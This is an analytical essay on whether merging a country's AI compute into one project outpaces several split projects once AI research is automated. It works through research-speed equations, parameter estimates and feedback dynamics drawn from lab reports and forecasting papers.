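# Does one AI project with all the compute outpace several that share it, once AI research is automated?

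## What is being compared: one project or several with the same chips

Developers train and test advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems on specialised chips, whose capacity is usually called compute. A country with a given stock of compute can put all of it into one research project or leave it spread across several independent ones. Some plans for governing AI would merge the leading Western developers into a single project. The merged project could be expected to be fast because it would have everyone's chips. But it might also have more bureaucracy than any of the projects it replaced, and it would have no rival at home, both of which could slow it. The effect on speed depends on which of these factors weighs more, and the balance may shift once AI systems do the research themselves. Whether a merger would be desirable is a separate question.

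A country with 100 units of compute could put all 100 into one project (the pooled project) or give 20 units to each of five (the split projects). The two cases differ only in how the compute is divided.

Holding total compute fixed matters because a real merger might well change it. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that OpenAI used around 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. A government could therefore build a very large project partly from chips that no leading developer was using. That project would be faster because it had more total compute, so its speed would not show whether pooling a fixed supply of chips helps.

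### What the chips do, and who does the research

A research project uses compute in three ways. It trains models, which means adjusting a model's internal numbers on large amounts of data until the model performs well. It runs experiments, usually smaller training runs that test an idea before the project uses it in a large run. The compute used for experiments is called experiment compute. The project also runs existing models, which use compute for every answer they produce.

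Running models used to have little to do with research, but models now write code, launch experiments and read the results. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), Chan, Winter and colleagues, who include staff of OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic, therefore divide the inputs to research into people, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers. They also estimate how many AI researchers OpenAI's chips could run. OpenAI can generate on the order of 10 trillion tokens a day (a token is a fragment of text, roughly a short word). On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which the estimate treats as one researcher's working day. Dividing the two gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, and the paper allows a factor of ten in either direction. The estimate assumes that a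 model as good as an expert researcher would need no more compute to run than today's models, which nobody knows yet. Still, even the low end, 2 million, is far above the thousands of researchers at the leading companies.

Within a company, chips move between jobs fairly easily. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its most capable model, Astra, for security reasons. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published that September, reports that in one class of training work, the chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59 percent in a week, and about 85 percent of the lost allocation went to other models. So a project in the example that receives 80 more units of compute can use them wherever they help most.

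AI research is automated when AI systems do nearly all of the work, which includes much more than programming. OpenAI, following a scheme by Epoch AI, divides its research into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing ideas, building code and datasets, running the training, analysing results and communicating them. Between January and August 2026, its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps) took on more of every kind of work, but high-level planning remained a minimal fraction of their output.

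By late 2026 the laboratories have partly automated AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Anthropic says that its model Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's research and development as of August, up from under 1 percent in February, as Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reported. "Leads" means that Claude completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Anthropic says that Claude does not work fully autonomously in any area the company has measured.

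These are the companies' own measurements, and OpenAI calls its efforts preliminary. An outside test was less encouraging about the hardest part of the job. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked leading models to discover a training technique as good as one human researchers had recently published, which the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15 percent of the human technique's gain. This is an early result based on a single technique, but it is consistent with what the companies report about planning.

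Even before AI research is automated, people already work with a great many AI agents, so any comparison of before and after has to start from people with that help. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that the nonprofit METR, which Anthropic invited to review internal data and interview staff, concluded that the company was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier.

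### What "faster" means

Whether the pooled project is faster depends on what one measures. Suppose a project with 20 units of compute makes one useful discovery a month and a project with 100 units makes three.

If we compare the fastest project in each country, the pooled project is three times as fast, because no project in the divided country makes more than one discovery a month.

The country as a whole, however, can make more progress when the compute is split. The five split projects make five discoveries a month in total, while the pooled project makes three. If all five discoveries are different, the country gains more each month from splitting the compute than from pooling it. If all five are the same, it gains a third as much. Pooling produces more progress only when fewer than three of the five discoveries are distinct. But if each company keeps its discovery secret, no model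 uses all five.

Another way to compare the arrangements is by the date at which a given capability first appears anywhere in the country. This date depends partly on how much working time the merger itself takes up. Suppose the reorganisation stops all work for six months, after which the pooled project makes its three discoveries a month. A capability nine discoveries away then arrives after nine months under either arrangement. Anything closer arrives sooner if the projects stay separate, and anything further off arrives sooner if they merge. Luck matters for this measure too, because the country needs only one of its five projects to get there early.

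People who disagree about pooling compute may be measuring different things. Someone worried about a foreign competitor probably cares about the date a project reaches a given capability, while an economist may care more about the country's total knowledge. The speed of the fastest project is the most convenient measure for studying the effect of compute, because it leaves aside the one-time disruption of a merger and the question of who learns from whom.

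### Moving the chips, or the chips and the people

"Pooling" is also ambiguous. A government could take the chips from four of the five projects and give them to the fifth without changing its staff. Or it could merge the organisations, so that the researchers move with the chips. Suppose each split project has 1,000 human researchers, and 20 units can run 20 million AI researchers, which is Chan and colleagues' central estimate for OpenAI.

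| | Compute | Human researchers | AI researchers, once research is automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of five split projects | 20 units | 1,000 | 20 million |
| Pooled project, chips only | 100 units | 1,000 | 100 million |
| Pooled project, chips and staff | 100 units | 5,000 | 100 million |

While people do the research, pooling only the chips is very different from pooling both chips and staff. Pooling only the chips gives each researcher five times as much compute but adds no researchers to think of ways to use it. Pooling both makes everything five times as large, so each researcher has the same amount of compute as before.

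Once research is automated, the difference mostly disappears, because the researchers run on the chips and go to whoever receives them. But a pooled project that took over only the hardware would not get the unpublished methods, data and trained models of the four projects that lost their chips. It would fill all 100 units with copies of its own model and would have to rediscover whatever the others knew.

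AI agents seem to be starting to do the work of staff. OpenAI asked its researchers how much of their team's compute they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months and, separately, how much of its headcount. The median answers were 30 percent of compute and 40 percent of headcount. Answers to hypothetical questions are weak evidence, but these researchers were apparently more willing to give up staff than compute.

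### The claim

The speed ratio is the research speed of the pooled project divided by that of the fastest split project. In the invented example it is three. The claim to be tested is that this ratio is larger after AI research is automated than before:

speed ratio after automation > speed ratio before automation

The table suggests why someone might believe it. Before automation, transferring the chips multiplies one input to research, compute, by five and leaves the other, people, unchanged. After automation, the same transfer multiplies both. OpenAI expects something similar within the company, though this is not a measurement. It calls compute a "gating factor" for progress that may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink.

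But the argument depends heavily on which kind of pooling one starts from. If a merger before automation would have moved the staff as well as the chips, both inputs would already have grown fivefold, and automation would not make the gain in inputs from merging any larger. A defender of the claim would then need another reason, for example that 100 million copies of one model are easier to organise than 5,000 people.

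The claim can hold even if the pooled project is slower than the fastest split project throughout, as when the ratio of their speeds rises from 0.8 to 0.9. A larger ratio can also come with a shorter lead in calendar time. Suppose the ratio is two before automation, and the fastest split project needs 24 months to reach some capability. The pooled project needs 12 months, so it leads by a year. If automation makes the split project ten times as fast and raises the ratio to three, the split project needs 2.4 months for the same work and the pooled project needs 0.8, so the lead shrinks to about seven weeks. Whether seven weeks at the new pace are worth more than a year at the old one depends on how much can happen in that time.

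### The disagreement

In the Forethought research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024, updated March 2025), Hadshar and Davidson think that combining all Western compute would speed up the development of AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do). But they also think a centralized project would likely be more bureaucratic, and that having fewer projects might mean less innovation. They find it "not obvious" what the net effect would be, and their summary lists it as an open question.

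Hadshar and Davidson do not quantify either side. They also don't distinguish transferring chips from merging staff, or ask whether the speed-up would be larger once AI systems do the research. An appendix discusses economies of scale. They expect pressure towards fewer projects as training runs become more expensive, though not necessarily towards one, since competition might increase innovation enough to justify the duplicated costs. This argument is about how many projects are worth paying for, and a second project can be worth its cost even if it slows down the first by taking half its chips.

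One reader of the note objected that it overlooked how well the merged project would be run. The reader argued that teams with identical compute could progress at very different rates, because a project's speed depends on thousands of small decisions about whom to hire, which directions to pursue, how to debug a training run and how to share knowledge between teams. A badly run organisation with ten times the budget might achieve less than a well-run one. The reader thought a single national project would probably be managed less well than the best of several competing companies, and had a gut feeling that full consolidation would slow progress. The person who replied on behalf of the note pointed out that it does mention bureaucracy and reduced innovation, then tentatively agreed with the reader, but said a large enough difference in compute might change the conclusion.

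The objection has force against a merger of organisations, because the fastest of five projects is selected by its results and a merged project is not. It has less force against a transfer of chips alone, since the government could give all 100 units to the company that was already the best run, provided it could identify that company and the company stayed well run with five times the hardware.

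Automation may also take over some of the small decisions on the reader's list. Several teams at OpenAI used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken down. Attendance fell in 2026 as agents took on the troubleshooting, and one team stopped holding them. But a good team can still be far better than a mediocre one at choosing which research directions to pursue.

If five times the compute makes a project three times as fast, the best split project must get more than three times as much out of each unit of effort to outpace the pooled project. If the speedup is only one and a half times, a much smaller advantage in management is enough. The required advantage depends on the compute exponent, which expresses how steeply a project's research speed rises with its compute.

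## How much faster a project runs with more compute, before and after automation

Economists often describe the speed of research with an equation that multiplies the inputs to research by a term for how much researchers have already discovered. For AI research it reads

dA/dt = k · E^α · L^λ · A^(1−β)

A is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when the training compute needed to reach a given capability halves. The left-hand side, dA/dt, is the rate at which A rises, used here as the project's research speed. E is experiment compute, and L is research labour, the number of people or AI systems doing research at the same time. The constant k covers everything else, including how well the project is run.

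The exponent α describes how much a project gains from running more experiments. Giving the same researchers five times the experiment compute multiplies research speed by 5^α. The project would be five times as fast if α were 1, 2.2 times as fast if it were 0.5, and no faster if it were 0. α is probably below 1, since a project presumably runs its most promising experiments first and spends extra compute on less promising ones.

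The exponent λ does the same for researchers. It is below 1 partly because researchers working at the same time duplicate work or have to wait for one another's results. This loss is called the parallelization penalty, or the "stepping on toes effect" in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*.

The last exponent, β, describes how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If β were zero, the same researchers with the same chips would improve efficiency by the same percentage every year. When β is above zero, that percentage shrinks as A grows, because the easy improvements have already been made. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives two examples of easy improvements that AI research has already used up, which are removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between model size and the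 amount of training data.

The equation goes back to a 1995 paper by the economist Charles Jones, whose version has a single research input. Applying it to AI requires splitting that input into compute and labour. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker do this in an appendix to *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025). They multiply compute by labour, each raised to its own exponent, which economists call a Cobb-Douglas function. This implies that 10 percent more compute always speeds up research by the same percentage, however many researchers the project has. That assumption is convenient but may well stop being true when researchers become extremely plentiful.

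To compare two projects, we divide one project's equation by the other's. If both start with the same algorithms and are equally well run, k and A^(1−β) cancel:

speed ratio = (ratio of experiment compute)^α × (ratio of researchers)^λ

So β has no effect on the speed ratio at the start, although it matters later, once the pooled project has pulled ahead.

### The argument that automation raises the ratio

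Suppose the pooled project has N times as many chips as each split project, and every project spends the same fraction of its chips on experiments. While people do the research, the extra chips add only experiments, so the pooled project runs N^α times as fast as each split project, and the compute exponent e is α.

Once AI systems do the research, a project's chips run its researchers as well as its experiments. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, which accompanied a 2025 scenario in which AI systems take over AI research, defines one milestone by the number and speed of the coding agents a company can run. A company reaches it when 5 percent of its compute can run 30 times as many agents as the company has human researchers, with each agent finishing tasks 30 times as fast as a person. Since the number of agents grows with the number of chips, the pooled project has N times the experiments and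 N times the researchers, and the compute exponent rises from α to α + λ.

If the exponents stay the same, automation raises the speed ratio by a factor of N^λ whenever λ is above zero. A large α makes the pooled project faster both before and after automation, but doesn't change this factor.

The assumption that all projects divide their chips in the same way is fairly safe because, under this equation, a fully automated project's research is fastest when it divides its research chips between experiments and researchers in the ratio α to λ, however many chips it has.

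With N times the chips, the pooled project could run N times as many copies of the same AI researcher, but it might prefer to run fewer copies that think for longer or work faster. It would do so only if that were more useful, so the true ratio could be somewhat above N^(α+λ). The ratio before full automation is probably a little above N^α, because people already work with AI agents, so chips already provide some research labour.

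One pair of estimates is 0.43 for α and 0.32 for λ. With five projects, the pooled project is about 2.0 times as fast as a split project before automation (5^0.43) and about 3.3 times as fast afterwards (5^0.75). The best of the five would have to be run twice as well to keep up with the pooled project before automation, and more than three times as well afterwards. With only two projects, the pooled project is 1.3 times as fast before automation and 1.7 times as fast afterwards.

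### If the staff move with the chips

These results are for a transfer of chips alone. If the staff move too, the speed ratio is N^(α+λ) even before automation.

| Speed ratio for five projects | People do the research | AI systems do the research |
|---|---|---|
| Chips only | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| Chips and staff | 3.3 | 3.3 |

Automation changes nothing in the second row, so the argument supports a full merger only if automation changes the exponents.

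A full merger seems the more natural comparison before automation. A government that took the chips from four leading companies would probably not want to leave their researchers without compute for experiments. Companies also tend to add chips and staff together. Whitfill and colleagues think a slowdown in compute growth would plausibly come with a slowdown in hiring, because the same investment pays for both.

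But a government can't move researchers as easily as chips, and many might refuse to join a national project. If half of the 5,000 researchers in the example left, the pooled project would have five times the chips of a split project and 2.5 times the people. It would run about 2.7 times as fast as a split project before automation and 3.3 times as fast after. So the more staff a merger loses, the more automation adds to the advantage of pooling.

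Automation could also change the exponents. If AI copies are better than people at dividing up work, λ will be larger for them. Increasing λ from 0.32 to 0.42 would raise the ratio after automation from 3.3 to 3.9, which would make the claim true even for a merger that kept all its staff.

α might rise too, because experiments become the scarce input. A project with millions of AI researchers would have far more ideas than its chips could test. The AI Futures Model, a forecasting model described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), allows for this. By default it raises experiment compute to the power 0.65 and coding labour to the power 0.5, then combines them so that the scarcer one counts for more. As AI coders multiply, additional coders matter less and less. The effective exponent on labour falls towards zero, and the exponent on compute rises towards 0.65.

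With those defaults, merging the chips and staff of five projects multiplies research speed by between 2.2 (5^0.5) and 2.8 (5^0.65). Automation moves the multiplier towards the upper end, so the claim also holds for a full merger. But automation raises the multiplier by at most 27 percent, much less than the rise from 2.0 to 3.3 for chips alone. How far AI labour can make up for missing experiments is a separate dispute. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* uses a formula of the same family, which gives a ceiling of about 30 times today's pace of progress when compute stays fixed, however many AI researchers a project adds.

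### Where the exponents come from

Statistics on how fast compute, staff and algorithmic efficiency have grown don't reveal the exponents when growth is steady. When compute and staff grow at constant rates, the equation leads to a constant rate of growth in efficiency, and the exponents affect that rate only through their ratios to β. Large exponents with a large β therefore fit the same history as small exponents with a small β.

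Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate for OpenAI, by Ho and Whitfill, in which the combined exponent α + λ is about 0.95 times β. That ratio fits a combined exponent of 0.75 if β is 0.79, or 0.38 if β is 0.40. In the first case, a fully automated project with all the compute runs 3.3 times as fast as one of five projects that split it. In the second, it runs 1.8 times as fast.

Forecasters have therefore mostly relied on asking people, usually about how much slower research would go with a tenth of the compute. If the answer is 2.5 times slower, α is 0.40, because 10^0.40 is about 2.5. If it is three times slower, α is 0.48. One informal estimate of 2.5 is based on guesses and a few poll questions, and assumes that researchers have had time to adapt to having fewer chips. The AI Futures Model has a similar input, the "slowdown from 10x less experiment compute". Its developers chose a value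 by polling AI researchers, and they say that only some of the model's numbers are based on data and the rest are "intuitive guesses".

Another problem is that this question asks about losing compute, whereas a pooled project gains it. If experiments and researchers depend on each other, taking chips away from a fixed staff slows research more than adding chips speeds it up. Five times the chips would then speed up an unchanged staff by less than the poll answers suggest, and the 2.0 figure for chips alone before automation would be too high.

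Forecasters estimate the labour exponent, λ, by judging how much faster research would go if every researcher worked faster, and how many extra researchers would have the same effect. The parallelization penalty converts extra researchers into an equivalent increase in researchers' speed. With a penalty of 0.5, four times as many researchers achieve as much as the original team working twice as fast. The AI Futures Model uses 0.5 for coding, and an earlier model by Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's note on a single Western project, uses 0.7. Multiplying these by a guess of 0.6 for the exponent on researchers' speed gives a λ of 0.30 or 0.42.

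The pair used above, 0.43 and 0.32, comes from a footnote in an online discussion about whether small experiments are enough to discover large algorithmic improvements. The footnote's author worked backwards from the survey numbers behind AI 2027. The author's own guess was that a company with a fifth of its compute and the same staff would make algorithmic progress about half as fast, and that a fully automated company with the same cut in compute would be 3.5 times slower. This is a little above the 3.3 that the pair implies, because the author expected experiments to matter more after automation and thought that having fewer chips might also make the AI researchers slower or less capable.

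The table shows how much the speed ratio for five projects depends on these choices when only the chips move.

| Basis for the exponents | α | λ | Before automation | After automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked back from survey answers | 0.43 | 0.32 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| Guesses and polls, penalty of 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 1.9 | 3.1 |
| Guesses and polls, penalty of 0.7 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 1.9 | 3.7 |
| Two-thirds weight on labour, sum of 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.5 | 3.3 |
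| Two-thirds weight on labour, sum of 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.7 | 5.0 |
| All weight on compute, sum of 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

The two-thirds weight on labour is Ho and Whitfill's estimate for OpenAI, and the calculations are illustrative. When the exponents add up to 1, doing more work at once causes no overall loss of efficiency, so five times the inputs make a fully automated project five times as fast. This probably overstates the benefit of pooling compute.

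In the last row, labour has no effect on research speed, so automation adds nothing even when only the chips move. Whitfill and colleagues assume this in their main model, where experiment compute is the only input. They chose this assumption partly because it is plausible and partly because it simplifies the mathematics, and they acknowledge that it is disputable.

If the weights on compute and labour always sum to 0.75, moving weight from compute to labour leaves the ratio after automation at 3.3 but lowers the ratio before automation from 3.3 to 1.5. People who agree about how fast an automated pooled project would be can therefore still disagree about whether automation is the reason.

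None of these numbers comes from observing a company whose compute changed while everything else stayed the same. The direction of the effect for chips alone is much better supported than its size, since it requires only that additional researchers help at all.

### When AI systems do only part of the research

Tadepalli models the period between research done entirely by people and research done entirely by AI systems, when AI systems can do some of the tasks and people have to do the rest. Doing more of one task only partly makes up for doing too little of another, so the tasks left to people eventually limit the team's overall progress. If AI systems can do half of the tasks, even unlimited compute raises a team's research capacity to only about six times what the people could manage alone, at Tadepalli's central estimate of how well one task substitutes for another.

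The model leaves out experiments and counts only the compute that runs AI researchers, but its formula can still give the labour part of the speed ratio. The next table combines that formula with the exponents 0.43 and 0.32. It assumes, purely for illustration, that when the compute is split, each project's chips provide ten times as much research labour as its human staff.

| Share of tasks AI systems can do | Increase in research labour from five times the chips | Speed ratio, chips only | Speed ratio, chips and staff |
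|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| Half | 1.2 times | 2.1 | 3.3 |
| Three-quarters | 2.1 times | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| Nine-tenths | 3.8 times | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| All | 5 times | 3.3 | 3.3 |

When half of the tasks are automated, automation has added almost nothing to the advantage of pooling chips, because the pooled project has a great deal of AI labour for those tasks but no additional people for the rest. Most of the increase comes as the automated share rises from half to nine-tenths. A pooled project that also took the other projects' staff would have five times as much of both kinds of labour, so its speed advantage would be the same at every level of automation.

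Research might pass through that range quickly. Tadepalli uses METR's measurements of the time horizon, which is how long a task would take a skilled person if a model has a 50 percent chance of completing it. From the tasks in METR's test suite, he estimates that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60 percent of the work that only people could do before. The time horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. At that rate, going from half of the tasks automated to nine-tenths would take less than eight months, or about 19 months at the low end of his range for how research work is spread across tasks of different lengths.

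This assumes that METR's software and research tasks are representative of AI research, and that a task's length is what makes it hard to automate. There is reason to doubt the second assumption, because high-level planning was still a minimal part of what OpenAI's agents did in August 2026. If a few kinds of judgement take much longer to automate than the rest, the pooled project could spend years with plenty of AI labour and too few people.

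Tadepalli mainly asks whether AI research could keep accelerating with no increase in chips or human staff. In his model, this requires AI systems to take over the remaining human tasks fast enough. It also requires each doubling of cumulative research effort to more than double the amount of research each chip can do. He estimates that a doubling of effort has produced about 1.07 doublings of this efficiency, with a 95 percent interval from 0.45 to 2.52. The corresponding figure for taking over tasks is 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22. Both conditions hold in 49 percent of his simulations, though he warns against reading this as a probability. Efficiency is the weaker of the two in 80 percent of the simulations.

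This matters for pooling because, in the model, a project can double its AI labour either by running twice as many chips or by getting twice as much work out of each one. Tadepalli's central estimate is that efficiency has been growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year. At that rate, a pooled project with five times the chips would gain as much AI labour as a split project would from 21 months of efficiency improvements. Across his range of growth rates, that figure could be anywhere from ten months to almost four years. The model always leaves some tasks to people, so it doesn't apply once AI systems do all of the research.

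## How a difference in speed grows into a difference in capability

If a pooled project initially runs 3.3 times as fast as a split one with the same algorithms, it soon develops better algorithms. Once AI systems do all the research, better algorithms also strengthen the research workforce, because the same chips can run more AI researchers or train more capable ones. These researchers then find further improvements.

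If the projects differ only in speed, the pooled project reaches every milestone in the same fraction of the split project's time. The strength of this feedback does not change that fraction, but it does determine how large the gap in capability is on a given date.

### The feedback in the research equation

Suppose that doubling algorithmic efficiency, A, doubles the research labour a project gets from its chips. With a fixed stock of chips, the research equation then reduces to

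growth rate of A = s · A^m, where m = λ − β

The constant s contains everything that stays the same as the project learns, including its number of chips. Each doubling of A raises the growth rate by enlarging the workforce (λ) and lowers it by making the remaining improvements harder to find (β). Forecasters usually express this balance as the returns to research effort, r = λ/β, with compute held fixed. If r is above 1, m is positive and each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the one before, while if r is below 1, each doubling takes longer.

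The assumption about labour is convenient, and Forethought also makes it in its simulations. But A measures the efficiency of training, and more efficient training gives a project better AI researchers rather than more of them. Chan and colleagues have to assume that a gain in efficiency is equivalent to a proportional gain in the number of researchers, an assumption they call potentially questionable. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, describes the result as a "labour explosion" and treats it as something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

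### The same path at a different pace

Ord calculates how long a project takes to reach any level of A by adding up the time it spends on each small improvement along the way:

time to reach level A′ = ∫ dA / f(A), from the starting level to A′

Here f(A) is the project's research speed at level A. If the pooled project is 3.3 times as fast as the split project at every level, the split project takes 3.3 times as long to make each small improvement, and therefore 3.3 times as long to reach each level. The ratio of arrival times doesn't depend on the shape of f, so it stays constant even if the feedback strengthens or weakens along the way.

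Suppose s is 1 a year for the pooled project and 0.3 a year for the split project, which is about the ratio for five projects after automation. Both start at A = 1. Solving the equation gives A = (1 − m·s·t)^(−1/m) after t years, or e^(s·t) if m is zero.

| m | Gap after one year | After two years | After three years | Pooled project reaches A = 16 | Split project reaches A = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
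| 0.25 | 2.3-fold | 8.4-fold | 92-fold | 2.0 years | 6.7 years |
| 0 | 2.0-fold | 4.1-fold | 8.2-fold | 2.8 years | 9.2 years |
| −0.5 | 1.7-fold | 2.4-fold | 3.0-fold | 6.0 years | 20 years |

After one year, the gap between the pooled and split projects is similar in every row. After three years, it is 92-fold with strong feedback but only threefold with weak feedback, where it can never exceed about 11-fold. Yet in every row, the split project takes 3.3 times as long as the pooled project to reach A = 16. Strong feedback shortens the pooled project's lead in calendar time from 14 years to less than five.

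These are gaps in training efficiency, so a 92-fold gap means that the split project needs 92 times as much compute to train an equally capable model. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough conversion to capability. Each doubling of training efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. By this conversion, the threefold gap is about 7 points and the 92-fold gap about 29. For comparison, Anthropic's 2026 model Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than its Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025.

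If the pooled project loses six months of work to the merger, it still catches up with the split project less than nine months after the merger began, for any value of m.

Unlike an advantage in speed, a head start leaves the gap in time constant. If two projects are equally fast (s = 1) but one starts six months later, it stays six months behind. With m = 0.25, the gap in efficiency grows from 1.9-fold after one year to fivefold after three, whereas with m = −0.5 it shrinks from 1.4-fold to 1.2-fold over the same period. So a project that starts earlier can increase its lead in efficiency without being faster, if the feedback is strong enough.

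The ratio of arrival times stays constant only if the total stock of chips is fixed. If the stock grows every year, the split project does more of its work when everyone has more chips. Suppose growth in the country's chips alone doubled every project's research speed each year. With m = 0.25, the pooled project would reach A = 16 after 1.3 years and the split project after 2.5, so the ratio would fall from 3.3 to 2.0. The pooled project would still be 3.3 times as fast as the split project at any given level of efficiency and stock of chips.

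### Where the formula stops being believable

Under the formula with m = 0.25, the pooled project's efficiency becomes infinite after exactly four years. Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes this would happen. A formula can still accurately describe a long stretch of progress before it fails, just as exponential growth often describes a population that will eventually run out of food.

By the third year of the example, the pooled project has improved its efficiency 256-fold and its growth rate has risen fourfold. An efficiency gain of that size isn't absurd, since Cunningham and colleagues report that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of about 700 between 2019 and 2026. But at 3.9 years the formula gives a 2.6 million-fold improvement, and there is little reason to trust it.

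Efficiency presumably has a ceiling, which would eventually let the split project catch up. If no project could improve its algorithms more than 100-fold, the pooled project would reach that ceiling after 2.7 years, with a lead of about 40-fold. The lead would then shrink until the split project reached the ceiling after 9.1 years.

Time also limits how fast research can progress. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) points out that even infinitely many copies of a brilliant researcher could not make infinite progress in five minutes, because experiments take time and some discoveries build on others. The research equation does not include this limit. Economists developed it for economies in which research inputs grow by a few percent a year, not by orders of magnitude.

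Ord calls the time a project needs to go once round the feedback loop its "generation time". He points out that efficiency can't become infinite in a finite time unless the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero. Growth could still accelerate if it doesn't. For example, if the growth rate rose with the logarithm of efficiency, efficiency would eventually overtake any exponential but would remain finite.

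### Whether research would accelerate on fixed chips

Ho and Whitfill estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models, using the number of published papers as a stand-in for research effort. Their central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, which would mean acceleration. But only the estimate for language models has a 90 percent interval entirely above 1, from about 1.07 to 3.2.

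Paper counts are a weak measure of effort. For example, language models rely heavily on residual connections, which were inspired by work in computer vision, and a count of language papers leaves that work out. Ho and Whitfill also had only average rates of efficiency improvement, so they had to assume steady progress.

Chan and colleagues use these estimates to calculate how quickly a fully automated project might accelerate. Averaged over the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so m is 0.39 and each doubling of efficiency takes about 76 percent as long as the previous one. They start from a recent estimate that software improvements alone double training efficiency every 4.5 months. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as today.

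The 17-month estimate depends on λ as well as r. A λ of 1.40 means that twice as many researchers make 2.6 times as much progress, which is hard to reconcile with a parallelization penalty. It would also make a fully automated pooled project 9.5 times as fast as one of five split projects. With the same r but a combined exponent of 0.75, as in the 3.3 figure, m falls to 0.21 and a split project takes about 30 months to accelerate tenfold. A pooled project running 3.3 times as fast would take nine months. Both would need to improve efficiency about 60,000-fold to get there, so they might well hit a ceiling first.

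A more serious problem is that compute grew quickly during the years these estimates cover. Some of the progress attributed to research effort may have needed the additional chips, which a project with fixed compute would not get. Ho and Whitfill guess from spending at leading laboratories that compute has about two-thirds of the weight in AI research and labour has one-third. (These weights reverse those in the table of exponents above. Using them raises the speed ratio for chips alone before automation from 1.5 to 2.2 when the exponents sum to 0.75.) If experiment compute stays fixed, labour is the only input that grows as efficiency improves. They therefore divide their estimates of r by three, which lowers them all to below 1, at roughly 0.4 to 0.6. Chan and colleagues leave this bottleneck out of their calculation for simplicity.

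Whether to divide by three depends on how much compute a useful experiment needs. If researchers can keep learning what they need from small models, doubling algorithmic efficiency doubles the number of experiments the same chips can run, and the original estimates apply. If experiments have to grow along with the best models, the efficiency gain doesn't allow more of them, and the division by three applies. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed: researchers can already extrapolate from very small training runs, but small experiments may reveal little about what works at the largest scales. If fixed compute puts a ceiling on the pace of research, as in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, r is lower still, because near the ceiling λ in effect falls to zero, and so does r.

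In the worked example, m = 0.25 corresponds to an r of 1.5 if experiments need less compute in step with efficiency gains and the combined exponent is 0.75. Giving labour a third of that exponent and setting β at 0.75 makes r one-third and m = −0.5. Both rows are therefore plausible. The estimates from OpenAI's inputs favour slowing progress, because they put r at about 0.95 even before the division by three. The paper counts favour the opposite conclusion, and neither kind of data is good enough to settle the matter.

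### The feedback at present

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress could already keep accelerating without more people or chips, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. They assume that research effort and training efficiency have both been tripling every year, so twice the effort goes with twice the efficiency. Each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the capabilities index. Acceleration is therefore self-sustaining only if a 4.5-point gain at least doubles research effort, which requires research productivity to rise by roughly 15 percent per point.

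Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain at 9 percent per point. In early 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's engineers later reported a fourfold gain, over a period in which the company's models improved by 16 points. A gain of 9 percent per point compounds to about fourfold over 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would lower the estimate, but 9 percent is also an average over the whole period, and they expect the gain per point to be rising. The 15 percent threshold is uncertain too. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months, so research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold a year. If efficiency has not sped up to match, the threshold is higher than 15 percent.

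This is compatible with an r above 1, because Chan and colleagues describe full automation, where doubling efficiency doubles research labour. Today, at 9 percent per point, doubling efficiency raises research effort by only about half, because people and chips still provide much of that effort. Today's feedback could sustain itself only if r, measured for all research effort together, were at least about 1.8, near the top of Ho and Whitfill's range. Chan and colleagues accept that productivity gains have not reached this threshold, though they think newer systems are probably getting close.

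If r turns out to be above 1, the pooled project would cross the threshold first. For a while, its progress could be speeding up without added chips or staff while the split project's progress was still slowing down, and a modest gap between them could start to widen quickly.

### When the leader can buy more chips

Outside this comparison, a developer's share of the chips isn't fixed. Better models bring in more revenue and investment, which pay for more chips, which help produce better models. Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that this is already happening at individual companies, although outside investors fund most of the laboratories' spending. As shares change, so does the speed ratio, and the ratio of arrival times is no longer constant.

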